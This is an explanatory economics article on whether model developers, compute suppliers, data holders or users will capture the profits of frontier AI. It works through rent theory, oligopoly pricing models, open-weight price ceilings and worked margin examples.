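# Who Will Collect the Profits of Frontier AI: Owners of Model Weights, Computing Capacity or Data

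## What a rent on an AI model would be

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the highest capability currently available. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models, and they sell access to businesses and the public. Their sales have grown fast, but they may not keep much of the money. Part of every sale goes to whoever owns the chips and data centers, and many customers reach the model through another company's product and pay that company first. Economists call the income at stake rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, after investors have received a normal return for their capital and risk.

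### How a model turns into income

Training a model produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the weights. The developer pays up front for computing time, researchers' salaries and data. Once the file exists, copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, from a set of free economics textbooks, calls goods like this "artificially scarce" when a seller could supply more users at no extra cost but shuts some of them out. Running the model, known as inference, does cost money each time, because every answer uses chip time and electricity.

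The developer has to decide who gets the file of weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the file to itself, on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over an API, a connection that lets one program call another. Closed developers charge for each use, usually by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. The price includes a markup over the cost of running the model, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a modelling paper, treats that markup as the rent. Developers also sell monthly subscriptions, and some license a model for others to build on.

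Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer can still earn money from it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites Alibaba, which gives away the weights of its Qwen models and bills companies that want Alibaba to host and run them. The paper treats openness as a matter of degree, which a developer sets together with its fee. Developers also change how open their models are. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI kept its flagship models closed and added open-weight ones.

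The billing unit is a poor guide to what the customer is buying. A firm can pay by the token for raw access to a model or for an agent that does its bookkeeping. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the second kind of product is much easier to defend against a cheaper rival.

### Who pays whom

In the simplest picture, which Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* sets out for investors, users pay an application company, which pays a model developer for tokens. The developer rents computing capacity from a cloud company, which buys chips. Cursor, a tool for programmers, is one such application and combines models from several developers. Anthropic, a model developer, pays SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month to use its Colossus data center, according to TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026). Nvidia designs most of the chips, the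 Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a few companies make the memory.

Developers have used up much of the public text and now buy private data collections. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) puts the price of these deals at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the deals pay nothing to the people who created the material.

Many AI companies operate in more than one layer of the industry. OpenAI, for example, builds its own models and sells ChatGPT directly to subscribers, with no application company in between. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers (computing power, infrastructure, data, models and applications) and finds that the large listed American firms now sell in three or four of them on average, up from two in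 the early 2000s. This makes rents hard to locate. If a company designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and puts its own model into its own search engine, outsiders may be able to see its total profit but not which layer earned it.

### Four kinds of rent

The textbook definition of a rent is a payment for something "in excess of the minimum payment necessary to have it supplied". *Taxation of Economic Rents* (Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey, 2020) adopts this definition and widens it slightly. In an example from Caplan's *What is a Quasi-Rent?*, a worker who earns 10 dollars an hour and could get 9 elsewhere has a rent of 1 dollar. For a company, the minimum includes the return its investors could have had elsewhere at similar risk, so a company can be healthy without earning any rent.

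A firm earns monopoly rent because it has no rivals. In Caplan's example, a government grants one firm the sole right to sell salt, and the price rises although the salt is no better. Similarly, if a rule let only one developer sell models to hospitals, that developer could charge more without improving its models.

Scarcity rent goes to the owner of something that others cannot quickly make more of. Land is the standard example, and Schwerhoff and colleagues think it is one of very few true ones, because people can usually use technology to get around other shortages. In AI, the closest example is chips. *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that the rental price of Nvidia's older Hopper chips was rising in 2026, when TSMC could not make enough advanced chips to meet demand. Owners who had bought Hoppers years earlier collected the increase without doing anything to earn it. This kind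 of scarcity rent lasts only until enough new factories are built, which could take a long time.

A temporary innovation rent is the reward for being ahead. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, counts only profit above the normal, risk-adjusted return on the money spent innovating, and gives a simple rule for the price. If the old way of doing a task costs C₀ and the new way costs C₁, the innovator charges

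P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁),

where α is the share of the saving that the innovator can hold on to. Suppose a task costs 10 dollars by hand and 2 dollars with a model, and α is a quarter. The price is then 4 dollars. The developer takes 2 dollars over cost and the customer saves 6. Imitators wear the share down, so that after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). At the decay rate Nordhaus uses in his estimates, λ = 0.2 a year, it halves in about three and a half years. A developer whose model is the best at writing code for six months, and who charges extra for those six months, is on a much steeper version of the same curve.

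Quasi-rent causes most of the confusion. Alfred Marshall explained the idea in *On Rent* in 1893, using the example of a manufacturer whose factory is standing idle. The manufacturer gains from any order that pays more than its direct cost in materials, wages and wear. But when deciding whether to build another factory, the same manufacturer sees no real surplus until the price also covers the plant, the risk and a normal profit. A trained model is like the idle factory. A manager deciding whether to answer one more request sees nearly everything the customer pays above the cost of inference as surplus, while an investor deciding whether to fund the next training run sees it as ordinary repayment.

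The last two kinds are hard to tell apart from outside, and one model's success is poor evidence of which is present. In Caplan's account, high rewards attract more inventors until inventing pays, on average, no better than anything else. The winners' large profits then offset the losers' losses. If five companies each spend a billion dollars on training and one of them earns its money back several times over, there may be no rent in the business as a whole.

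The kind of rent also matters for policy. A government can take away land rent without reducing the amount of land. But if it taxed away the income that repays a training run, or forced prices down to the cost of inference, developers would have little reason to pay for another training run.

### Following 100 dollars

In an illustrative case, a customer spends $100 on a coding assistant. The application company keeps $50 and pays $50 to a model developer for tokens. The developer pays a cloud company $20 for inference and keeps $30. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is therefore 60 percent. The cloud company keeps $8 and spends $12 on chips. The chip designer keeps $7 and pays $5 to the firms that make the chips and the memory.

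Suppose the developer also spent 30 dollars on training for every 50 dollars the model earns over its lifetime, with 20 going to rented computing capacity and 10 to researchers and data. The 20 dollars for computing passes down the same chain and is split in the same proportions.

| Who keeps the money | Inference only | Training included |
|---|---|---|
| Application company | $50 | $50 |
| Model developer | $30 | $0 |
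| Researchers and data suppliers | $0 | $10 |
| Cloud company | $8 | $16 |
| Chip designer | $7 | $14 |
| Chip and memory manufacturers | $5 | $10 |
| Total | $100 | $100 |

The developer's gross margin is still 60 percent, but its operating margin, which also subtracts research, training and other running expenses, is zero. It earns no rent, and its investors did worse than zero rent implies, because they got their money back but nothing for the wait or the risk. The companies that supply computing capacity have doubled their revenue, but the cost of buildings, power and chip design must be subtracted before any of it can be counted as rent. Costs must also be subtracted from the application company's 50 dollars, which may all go on salaries and advertising.

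If training cost 15 dollars instead of 30, and investors needed 3 dollars as a normal return, the developer would have a rent of 12 dollars with the same gross margin.

A low operating margin doesn't prove that rents are absent. Developers charge the cost of the next model against income from the current one, and the next one usually costs far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that each model should count as a separate business. In his example, which Philipp Dubach summarizes, a model that costs 100 million dollars to train and brings in 200 million is profitable, even if the company as a whole reports a loss. But the 200 million is revenue, and the developer has to pay for inference out of it. At a gross margin of 60 percent, the model earns 20 million dollars more than it cost to train. At 50 percent it breaks even, and at 30 percent it loses 40 million. In *Can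 AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate a gross margin of about 30 percent for OpenAI's business in the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. They conclude that the gross profit did not cover the research spending of the four months before launch.

The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* offers a more hopeful version of Amodei's argument. It says that a company with a 50 percent gross margin can use half its computing capacity to serve customers, whose payments also cover the other half, used for research. This doesn't work while the company needs three times as much capacity every year. On this view, today's losses come from growth and will end when growth slows. That may be right, but if a developer that stops training loses its customers within months, then training is a running cost like any other, and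 the "each model is a business" accounts overstate the company's profits. Marshall observed that a short period in one industry may be a long one in another. A fair test would cover several generations of models and include the failed training runs.

### Value created and value captured

If the customer with the coding assistant would have paid up to 300 dollars for it, the 200-dollar difference is consumer surplus, which appears in nobody's accounts. We therefore can't infer much about AI companies' profits from a forecast that AI will create enormous value. Narayanan and Kapur expect the value to be enormous but doubt that developers can keep much of it by selling raw access to models.

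On average, past innovators have kept little of the value they created, which is a reason to doubt that AI companies will keep much. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the American nonfarm economy captured about 2.2 percent of the total gains from innovation after the Second World War. The share varies widely by industry. Nordhaus notes that drug companies keep a substantial fraction, while farmers did not grow rich even though farm productivity rose very fast. This average can't be used to predict which of these AI will resemble, and even 2 percent of a large enough sum would make a few companies extremely profitable.

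### Three kinds of control, four answers

A company can keep value only if it controls something that others need and cannot easily get. Model weights are easy to copy, so control over them depends on secrecy or on a license that others obey. Compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power, cannot be copied. A chip busy with one request cannot serve another, and a rival has to build or rent its own. Data is as easy to copy as weights, but it is scattered among publishers, hospitals, banks and manufacturers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that the records most useful for adapting a model to a business sit on the customer's own servers, and that contracts usually bar developers from training on them.

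The first answer is that model developers will collect the profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* states this view most directly. It argues that competition reduces the return on hardware because anyone can rent similar chips, while developers can keep charging a markup for their trained models and brands. Evidence would favor this view if developers earned more than a normal return over several generations of models, after covering all training costs, and kept their prices well above the cost of inference while comparable models were on sale.

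Others expect the owners of computing capacity to collect the profits, because few firms can supply it and developers must bid against each other for it. High profits at chip and cloud companies during a shortage are weak evidence for this. The evidence would be strong if profits stayed high after new factories and data centers opened, especially if suppliers raised prices whenever developers' revenue went up.

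A third group expects the profits to go to whoever holds the data and the customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models are interchangeable and that the value lies in private data, in fitting AI into a firm's operations and in being trusted to run it. An example would be an application company that replaced one developer's model with a cheaper one, lost no customers and kept the saving. Company accounts could be misleading here because developers are building applications too. If OpenAI makes its money because firms are unwilling to move their files and habits out of ChatGPT, the profit comes from the customer relationship, even though a model developer records it.

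Finally, the gains may go to users, because competition at every layer pushes prices toward cost. Quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. This decline alone does not show that users receive the gains, because costs also fell, and a seller whose costs fall faster than its prices keeps more per token. Stronger evidence would be prices that fall as fast as costs, with no layer earning above-normal returns for long. The comparison should use the price of a finished task, because AI agents use far more tokens for each job and a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls.

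## The case that model developers will keep the gains

In the February 2026 podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei how companies like Anthropic would ever make a profit. Amodei expects three or perhaps four companies to sell frontier models, about as many as there are big cloud providers. He argues that a newcomer might need $100 billion and would have to match the incumbents' other skills, and that its entry would lower the profit margins that attracted it. He also thinks models differ from one another more than cloud services do, since Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even different kinds of programming. He therefore expects margins to be above zero, though far from astronomical.

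Three developers already appear to hold most of the market for business customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40 percent of it at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent.

Some economists go further and warn that AI may be a natural monopoly, because training is expensive, answering a question is cheap, and a company with more users collects more data for its next model. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, as does Amodei, who associates monopolies with network effects like Facebook's. His case for profits requires only that a few rivals don't cut prices so far that their margins disappear.

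### What three rivals can charge

Amodei called this outcome a Cournot equilibrium, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Cournot. In Cournot's model, firms sell identical products. Each decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price is whatever buyers will pay for the total. A firm that sells one more unit earns money on that unit but lowers the price of everything else it sells. A small firm loses little from the lower price, so it keeps expanding until the price is close to cost. A firm with a third of the market loses more, so it stops sooner and the price stays higher.

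Let p be the price, c the cost of serving one more unit, and E the elasticity of market demand, meaning the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises 1 percent. An extra unit earns p − c. It also lowers the price by p/(EQ), where Q is total sales, and the firm loses that amount on each of its own q units. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, which happens when its margin (p − c)/p equals its market share q/Q divided by E. If there are n equal firms, each has a share of 1/n, so

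(p − c)/p = 1/(nE).

With three firms and E = 1, the gross margin is 33 percent, so a request that costs $1 to serve sells for $1.50. With four firms, the margin falls to 25 percent.

Those margins are well above zero, but well below what the industry reports. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts Anthropic's gross margin on inference at over 70 percent. (This Patel is Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) At a 75 percent margin, the request that costs 1 dollar sells for 4. Three Cournot rivals could charge that much only if E were about 0.44, meaning that a 10 percent price rise would reduce the quantity the whole industry sells by just 4.4 percent. Such unresponsive demand would be surprising, because use has grown so fast as prices fell, although better models probably explain much of that growth. If E is closer to 1, the small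 number of rivals explains about 50 cents of the 3-dollar markup. Differences between the models, or a shortage of capacity, would have to explain the other 2.50 dollars.

### How different the models are

Narayanan and Kapur consider models largely interchangeable and expect inference prices to fall toward cost. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) partly supports Amodei instead. It treats developers as contestants who divide their investment among skills such as math, coding and science to outscore each other. It finds that a growing number of models are at the frontier, but that there are lasting differences in what developers are relatively good at. A developer with an edge in coding can charge programmers extra for it, but with more models at the frontier, the next-best one is closer than it used to be.

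For pricing, the important number is how many customers a developer loses when it charges more. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated this from nearly three years of sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can change models by editing one line of text. In their model, the margin on differentiated products is

(p − c)/p = 1/(λ(1 − S) + ε),

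where λ measures how strongly price affects the choice between models, S is the developer's market share, and ε measures how much customers cut back on a model they keep using. If ε is zero, a developer with 27 percent of the market can sustain a 73 percent margin, the median that Zhang and colleagues observed, when λ is about 1.9. A price rise of 1 percent would then cost it about 1.4 percent of its sales.

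Customers on the marketplace seem to care even less about price than that. Comparing versions at different prices gives a λ of 0.69, and tracking sales after a developer changes a list price gives 0.87. Taken literally, estimates this low mean that developers charge too little, since a higher price would bring in more revenue from fewer requests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that expensive models have advantages the benchmarks miss, which would hide part of the response to price. They also had few price changes to study, because developers of closed models rarely change a list price after launch.

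Quality matters far more than price to OpenRouter's customers. Other things equal, a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the share. This is good evidence for Amodei's view, because these customers are among the easiest to lose and even they do not simply buy the cheapest adequate model. But it also means that a developer that falls behind on quality cannot easily win them back with a discount.

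### Scarce capacity and pricing by value

The boldest version of the case rests on what customers would otherwise pay. Nishball and colleagues argue that AI agents now do, for a few dollars' worth of tokens, jobs that used to take tens of hours and cost thousands of dollars. A developer that sets its price by the value of the job rather than the cost of inference could charge much more.

Suppose a job costs 1,000 dollars to do by hand and costs the developer 2 dollars to do with a model. At a 75 percent margin, the customer pays 8 dollars and the developer keeps 6 dollars, or 0.6 percent of the saving. If the developer kept 2.2 percent, Nordhaus's average for past innovators, the price would be about 24 dollars.

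Anthropic's pricing shows how a developer can keep the gains even when list prices fall. In November 2025 the company cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds, from 15 dollars to 5 per million input tokens and from 75 dollars to 25 per million output tokens. Nishball and colleagues think its margin on Opus rose anyway, because better software and newer chips cut the cost of serving even more. Anthropic's average price per token also rose, as most usage moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus. Anthropic then introduced a faster Opus at six times the regular price and announced a stronger model, Mythos, at five times the regular Opus price. SemiAnalysis was spending on Claude at a rate of almost 11 million dollars a year, and its analysts wrote that they would pay six times the Mythos price for a fast version.

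Nishball and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that rivals will undercut a developer's prices. First, they find open models noticeably worse at real office work. They therefore see very little effect on what Anthropic can charge from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model that costs 95 cents per million input tokens and 4 dollars per million output tokens. Second, no developer has enough computing capacity to serve the whole market. A company that already sells everything it can produce gains nothing by cutting its price, so its rivals can go on charging what the work is worth. This second reason is close to Cournot's reasoning, with the chip shortage limiting how much each firm can sell.

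SemiAnalysis is not a typical customer, though, and it was writing during an acute shortage. In August, Dylan Patel still said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that users kept most of the value. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts took about 600 million dollars off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, a small amount compared with quarterly revenue of 17 billion. The shortage hurt Anthropic more through its costs, as expensive short-term computing capacity helped push the company back to an operating loss.

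### Each model as its own business

A developer with a high gross margin must still pay for training out of it. Unlike Amodei's older example, the figures he gave Patel include the cost of serving customers. They are illustrative round numbers, not Anthropic's accounts.

| Billions of dollars | One model over its life | The company this year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 4 |
| Serving customers | −1 | −1 |
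| Training | −1 (last year's model) | −10 (next year's model) |
| Result | +2 | −7 |

The model has a gross margin of 75 percent and earns back its training cost plus 2 billion dollars. The company loses 7 billion because it is already paying for a successor that is ten times as expensive. At the same gross margin, the successor needs more than 13 billion in revenue to break even, over three times its predecessor's revenue. If the improvement disappoints, as Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, the company never recovers its very large investment.

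Real models have struggled to match the left-hand column. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 brought in about $2 billion in gross profit, against about $5 billion in research spending. The main difficulty is how little time a model has to earn back its cost. On OpenRouter, a frontier version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60 percent gross margin, a model that cost $1 billion to develop must reach annualized revenue of roughly $3 billion within a month of launch. They add that a single version is too narrow a unit to judge by, because developers build several versions on one base and carry data and methods forward to the next. This helps the developers' case but makes it harder to tell when any one model has earned back its cost.

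Patel objected that training the next model is part of the business. A developer that stopped would make a profit for two months, then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model. Amodei replied that the tenfold jumps must end. Computing capacity was tripling every year, but he expects even an economy transformed by AI to grow by only 10 to 20 percent. Once training budgets level off, each model costs about as much as the one before it, and the 2 billion in the left-hand column becomes the company's profit.

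Patel objected that a seller's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so developers would need to keep finding improvements forever. Amodei disagreed and pointed again to cloud computing, where a few companies earn steady margins selling very similar services. That spring, Patel raised the problem again in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, an essay contest announcement, where he wrote that cloud companies keep their margins because their customers find it hard to leave. But if progress at the frontier slows, open-weight developers can catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and customers can switch to the resulting models.

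Patel's argument is stronger. High entry costs explain why few companies will try to build a frontier model from scratch, but not why customers would keep paying a premium once an equally good model was free to download. A company that only wants to serve that model doesn't need 100 billion dollars. Amodei's answer therefore depends on the best models continuing to improve, or on customers having some other reason to stay. He also conceded that if AI systems learn to build AI systems, the ability could spread through the whole economy. Yet Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without that ability, according to the summary of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

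Even with level budgets, profit depends on how a developer divides its computing capacity. In another of Amodei's examples, a company pays 100 billion dollars a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in 150 billion, the other half goes to training, and 50 billion is left over. In general, if g is the gross margin and t the share of compute used for training, then

profit per dollar of compute = (g − t)/(1 − g),

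before salaries and other costs. The company makes money only if its gross margin is higher than its training share. Because it has to order capacity a year or two ahead, a bad forecast can decide the result. If demand falls short, the company is left with plenty of compute for research and a loss. If demand is higher than expected, it makes a large profit but has little left for research.

Amodei expects the share of compute used for training to settle around half, because each additional dollar of training buys less improvement than the one before. Dylan Patel thinks the share is already 60 percent and rising, and predicts that boards will choose building more powerful AI over paying dividends. At a gross margin of 73 percent, a developer that uses 60 percent of its compute for training makes a profit of 48 cents per dollar spent on compute. If training uses 70 percent, the profit falls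 to 11 cents.

### A research race can consume the margin

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) uses studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries to develop a theory of industries in which a few large companies compete by outspending one another. A sunk cost is money a company can't recover if it leaves the industry. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them, such as the cost of an efficient factory. As the market grows, more companies can afford that cost, and the industry becomes less concentrated. Other sunk costs, such as advertising and research, are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend. A bigger market makes it worth spending more on these to win customers, rivals have to match the spending, and the number of companies may never rise.

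To see the effect on profits, suppose the three Cournot rivals share a market worth 90 billion dollars a year, with E = 1. Each has 30 billion in revenue and, at a 33 percent margin, 10 billion in gross profit. If staying competitive costs each of them 10 billion a year in research, they break even. If the market grows to 360 billion and research still costs 10 billion, there is room for six companies, and competition halves the margin to 17 percent. If the three instead respond by raising their research budgets to 40 billion each, nobody else can afford to enter and the margin stays at 33 percent, but each company spends its entire gross profit of 40 billion on research.

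An industry can therefore have the features Amodei describes, with few firms, high entry costs and healthy gross margins, and still pay its investors no more than a normal return. In Sutton's model, companies keep entering until profit is zero, as a review of his book, *Sunk cost and market structure*, explains. That condition applies most directly to the last company to enter, so a company with better researchers or cheaper chips than the rest could still earn an above-normal return.

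Sutton's predictions about concentration have held up fairly well. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that markets with heavy advertising or research stay more concentrated, and that growth in market size reduces their concentration less. Whether AI belongs with them depends on how much a company can gain by outspending its rivals on research. Sutton calls this alpha in a later book on technology, which Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* reviewed. The OpenRouter estimates suggest that alpha is high for AI, at least in programming, where customers respond most strongly to a better model, though they respond much less in trivia. Korinek and Vipra write in a 2024 working paper that if the eventual rewards are as large as optimists believe, it makes sense for companies to compete now for future dominance.

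Developers can spend less than they earn if research runs into diminishing returns, as Amodei expects, or if there is no more computing capacity to buy. The LessWrong post *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* argues that Anthropic had run out of capacity to buy by the time its annualized revenue was $44 billion. That revenue would have paid for three or four gigawatts, more than the company could physically get, so it could hardly avoid making a profit. Such a profit may last only as long as the shortage. Nolan reports that by the autumn Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

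## The case that competition will pass the gains to users

In July 2026 Narayanan and Kapur argued that developers will not be able to charge much more for a frontier model than it costs to run, because the leading models are similar, their developers have similar costs, and any developer can cut its prices overnight. Customers would keep the value that developers cannot charge for. The argument applies only to raw access to models, since they expect developers to earn more from the applications they build on top.

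### Competing on price

In Cournot's model, companies choose how much to sell. Joseph Bertrand, another French mathematician, objected in 1883 that companies could set prices instead and let customers decide how much to buy. Suppose three developers sell identical models, a request costs $1 to serve, and all three charge the Cournot price of $1.50. Each earns 50 cents on a third of the requests. A developer that drops its price to $1.49 wins every customer and earns 49 cents on all the requests, nearly three times its old profit. The others then drop to $1.48, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $1, which leaves no developer with anything to recover its training costs. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost.

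Bertrand's sellers all offer the same product. Narayanan and Kapur think frontier models are nearly interchangeable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept pace with one another and customers can compare their models on hundreds of benchmarks. New developers also keep arriving. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and found that a model offering the best performance for its price usually keeps that position for only a few months. But the models do differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41 percent on a test of knowledge work, compared with 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both at business workflows. Anthropic chose the tests, but gaps of that size are hard to dismiss. Even in a price war, a developer with a better model can charge for the difference in quality.

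A developer with lower costs than its rivals can also keep some profit. If it can serve a request for 60 cents and it costs its rivals $1, it can charge 99 cents and keep 39. Narayanan and Kapur expect such cost gaps to be small because technical knowledge spreads quickly between developers.

A company that cuts its price must also be able to serve every customer it attracts. Narayanan and Kapur accept that computing capacity is short but expect the shortage to pass, which may not be enough to support their conclusion. In a standard extension of Bertrand's model, companies first build capacity and then compete on price, and under certain conditions they end up at Cournot's higher price. Developers have to order compute a year or two ahead, so Amodei's version could still hold after the shortage ends, unless the industry builds too much capacity.

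Zhang and colleagues found that developers of closed models rarely changed a list price after launch. They began doing so in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. At the old price, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on OpenAI's own chart. On September 22 OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models. The price of OpenAI's mid-sized Sol model fell from $30 per million output tokens in June to $10 in September. Woolf thinks the two companies were reacting to each other, but doubts that rivalry alone explains an 80 percent cut. Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 needed less compute than its predecessor. Where costs fell as fast as prices, customers paid less and developers kept their profit margins.

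Quick price changes can also help sellers avoid a price war. In Bertrand's model, companies set their prices once, but AI developers compete repeatedly. A developer that undercuts its rivals wins the whole market only until they match its price, after which none of them makes a profit. Three equal companies can therefore keep prices high without any agreement, provided each values the next period's profit at least two-thirds as much as this period's. This condition is easy to meet if rivals can respond within days. Narayanan and Kapur consider such collusion highly unlikely because cheaper models just below the frontier would take the business. The price cuts of 2026 support their view.

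The cheap end of the market fits Bertrand's conditions best. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4.1 Flash model in September 2026 and charges 60 cents per million output tokens off-peak and double at busy times, as Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. A month later, 31 companies were selling the same model, according to the price tracker ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). One seller, InferenceNet, which had not paid for the training, charged 30 cents, half of DeepSeek's off-peak price. Prices had still not converged, partly because the sellers differ in speed and reliability. The blogger thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, expects similar price competition in the rest of the market if progress slows and distilled copies catch up.

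### The ceiling set by open-weight models

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models would limit prices even if the frontier developers stopped undercutting one another. In spring 2026 the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They expect that many customers would settle for the weaker model if the price of Opus rose much further.

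How far it could rise depends on what a mistake costs the customer. Let P be the price of doing a task with the frontier model and Q its chance of success, let p and q be the same for the open-weight model, and let L be the cost of a failure, including the time someone spends fixing it. The frontier model is worth buying only if

P − p < (Q − q)L.

At the spring prices, a task that uses 2 million output tokens costs $2.30 with MiniMax, the open-weight model, and $50 with Opus, the frontier model. If MiniMax succeeds 70 percent of the time and Opus 90 percent, the extra $47.70 raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so it is worth spending only if a failure costs more than about $239. The next table repeats the calculation with later prices, including DeepSeek's off-peak price, and the same assumed success rates.

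| Frontier model | Open-weight model | Output price per million tokens | Extra cost of the task | Failure must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 | $25 against $1.15 | $47.70 | $239 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $20 against $0.60 | $38.80 | $194 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $10 against $0.60 | $18.80 | $94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $40 against $0.60 | $78.80 | $394 |

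These thresholds are fairly low. A failure that takes a $100-an-hour programmer two and a half hours to fix costs more than $239. If a failure cost $1,000, the customer in the spring example would pay up to $202.30 for the frontier model, or about $101 per million tokens, four times what Anthropic charged. If it cost $50, the limit would be about $6 per million. Open-weight models therefore hold down the price of work in which mistakes are cheap. Where mistakes are expensive, Garicano and Saa-Requejo's ceiling is too high to help customers much, so they depend on competition among frontier developers.

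The ceiling is lower when the customer can easily tell whether the task has succeeded, because they can try the open-weight model first and send only the failures to the frontier model. In the spring example, this costs an average of $17.30 ($2.30 plus 30 percent of $50), and the chance of success is at least as good as with Opus alone. Anthropic loses the seven tasks in ten that the open-weight model completes, and its premium is safest in work where errors are hard to spot.

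Output prices also exclude much of the cost of running an agent. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that this rereading accounts for 96 to 99 percent of spending on tokens. Rereading a million tokens costs 20 cents with Opus 5.5 and 0.3 cents off-peak with DeepSeek's model, a proportionally wider gap than for output. But a better model may need fewer tokens. If Opus 4.6 finished the task with half as many, the threshold would fall from $239 to about $114.

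The ceiling also depends on someone continuing to release good open-weight models. To make sure this happens, Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers, including European countries, jointly pay for a model one or two steps behind the frontier.

### What past innovators kept

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2 percent of the gains is the best-known evidence that users usually get most of them. He asked whether better technology mainly lowers prices or raises profits. In his model of American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001, innovators keep 7 percent of the cost saving from an innovation in the first year, according to the NBER summary, and that share falls by 20 percent a year. These figures are consistent with the 2 percent estimate at a discount rate of about 9 percent, since the innovator's share of a saving that lasts indefinitely is then worth 7 percent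 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20), or 2.2 percent of the total.

By the same formula, a developer with a short lead collects little of the total. If its share halves every six months, a first-year share of 7 percent is worth only about 0.4 percent of the total. Even a developer that starts with half the saving ends up with 3 percent. It can earn a similar share from its next model, but it has to pay to train that model too.

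Nordhaus applied his estimate to the dot-com boom. He calculated that if internet-era companies could keep 90 percent of the gains from their innovations, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only the historical share, the rise should have been $400 billion. He suspected that investors had badly overestimated how much of the gains the companies could keep.

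His number is less solid than its frequent use suggests. Companies don't report innovation profits separately, so the number depends on the model used to estimate them. The estimated profits are only 0.19 percent a year of the capital stock's replacement cost, so a small error would change the result a great deal. The data also end before Google and Facebook became large, and they cover a whole economy in which much useful knowledge belongs to nobody. A developer that keeps its weights secret may capture more of the gains than average.

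### Railways, electricity, fiber and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur also studied older industries that had to invest heavily before they could sell anything. American railroads returned an estimated 15 percent a year through 1860, while demand outran capacity. Then capacity caught up, competition cut margins, and many companies went bankrupt. In the late 1990s fiber-optic capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and telecom companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit. Narayanan and Kapur found two partial exceptions in cloud companies, which made it hard for customers to leave, and TSMC, which has almost no rivals in making the most advanced chips.

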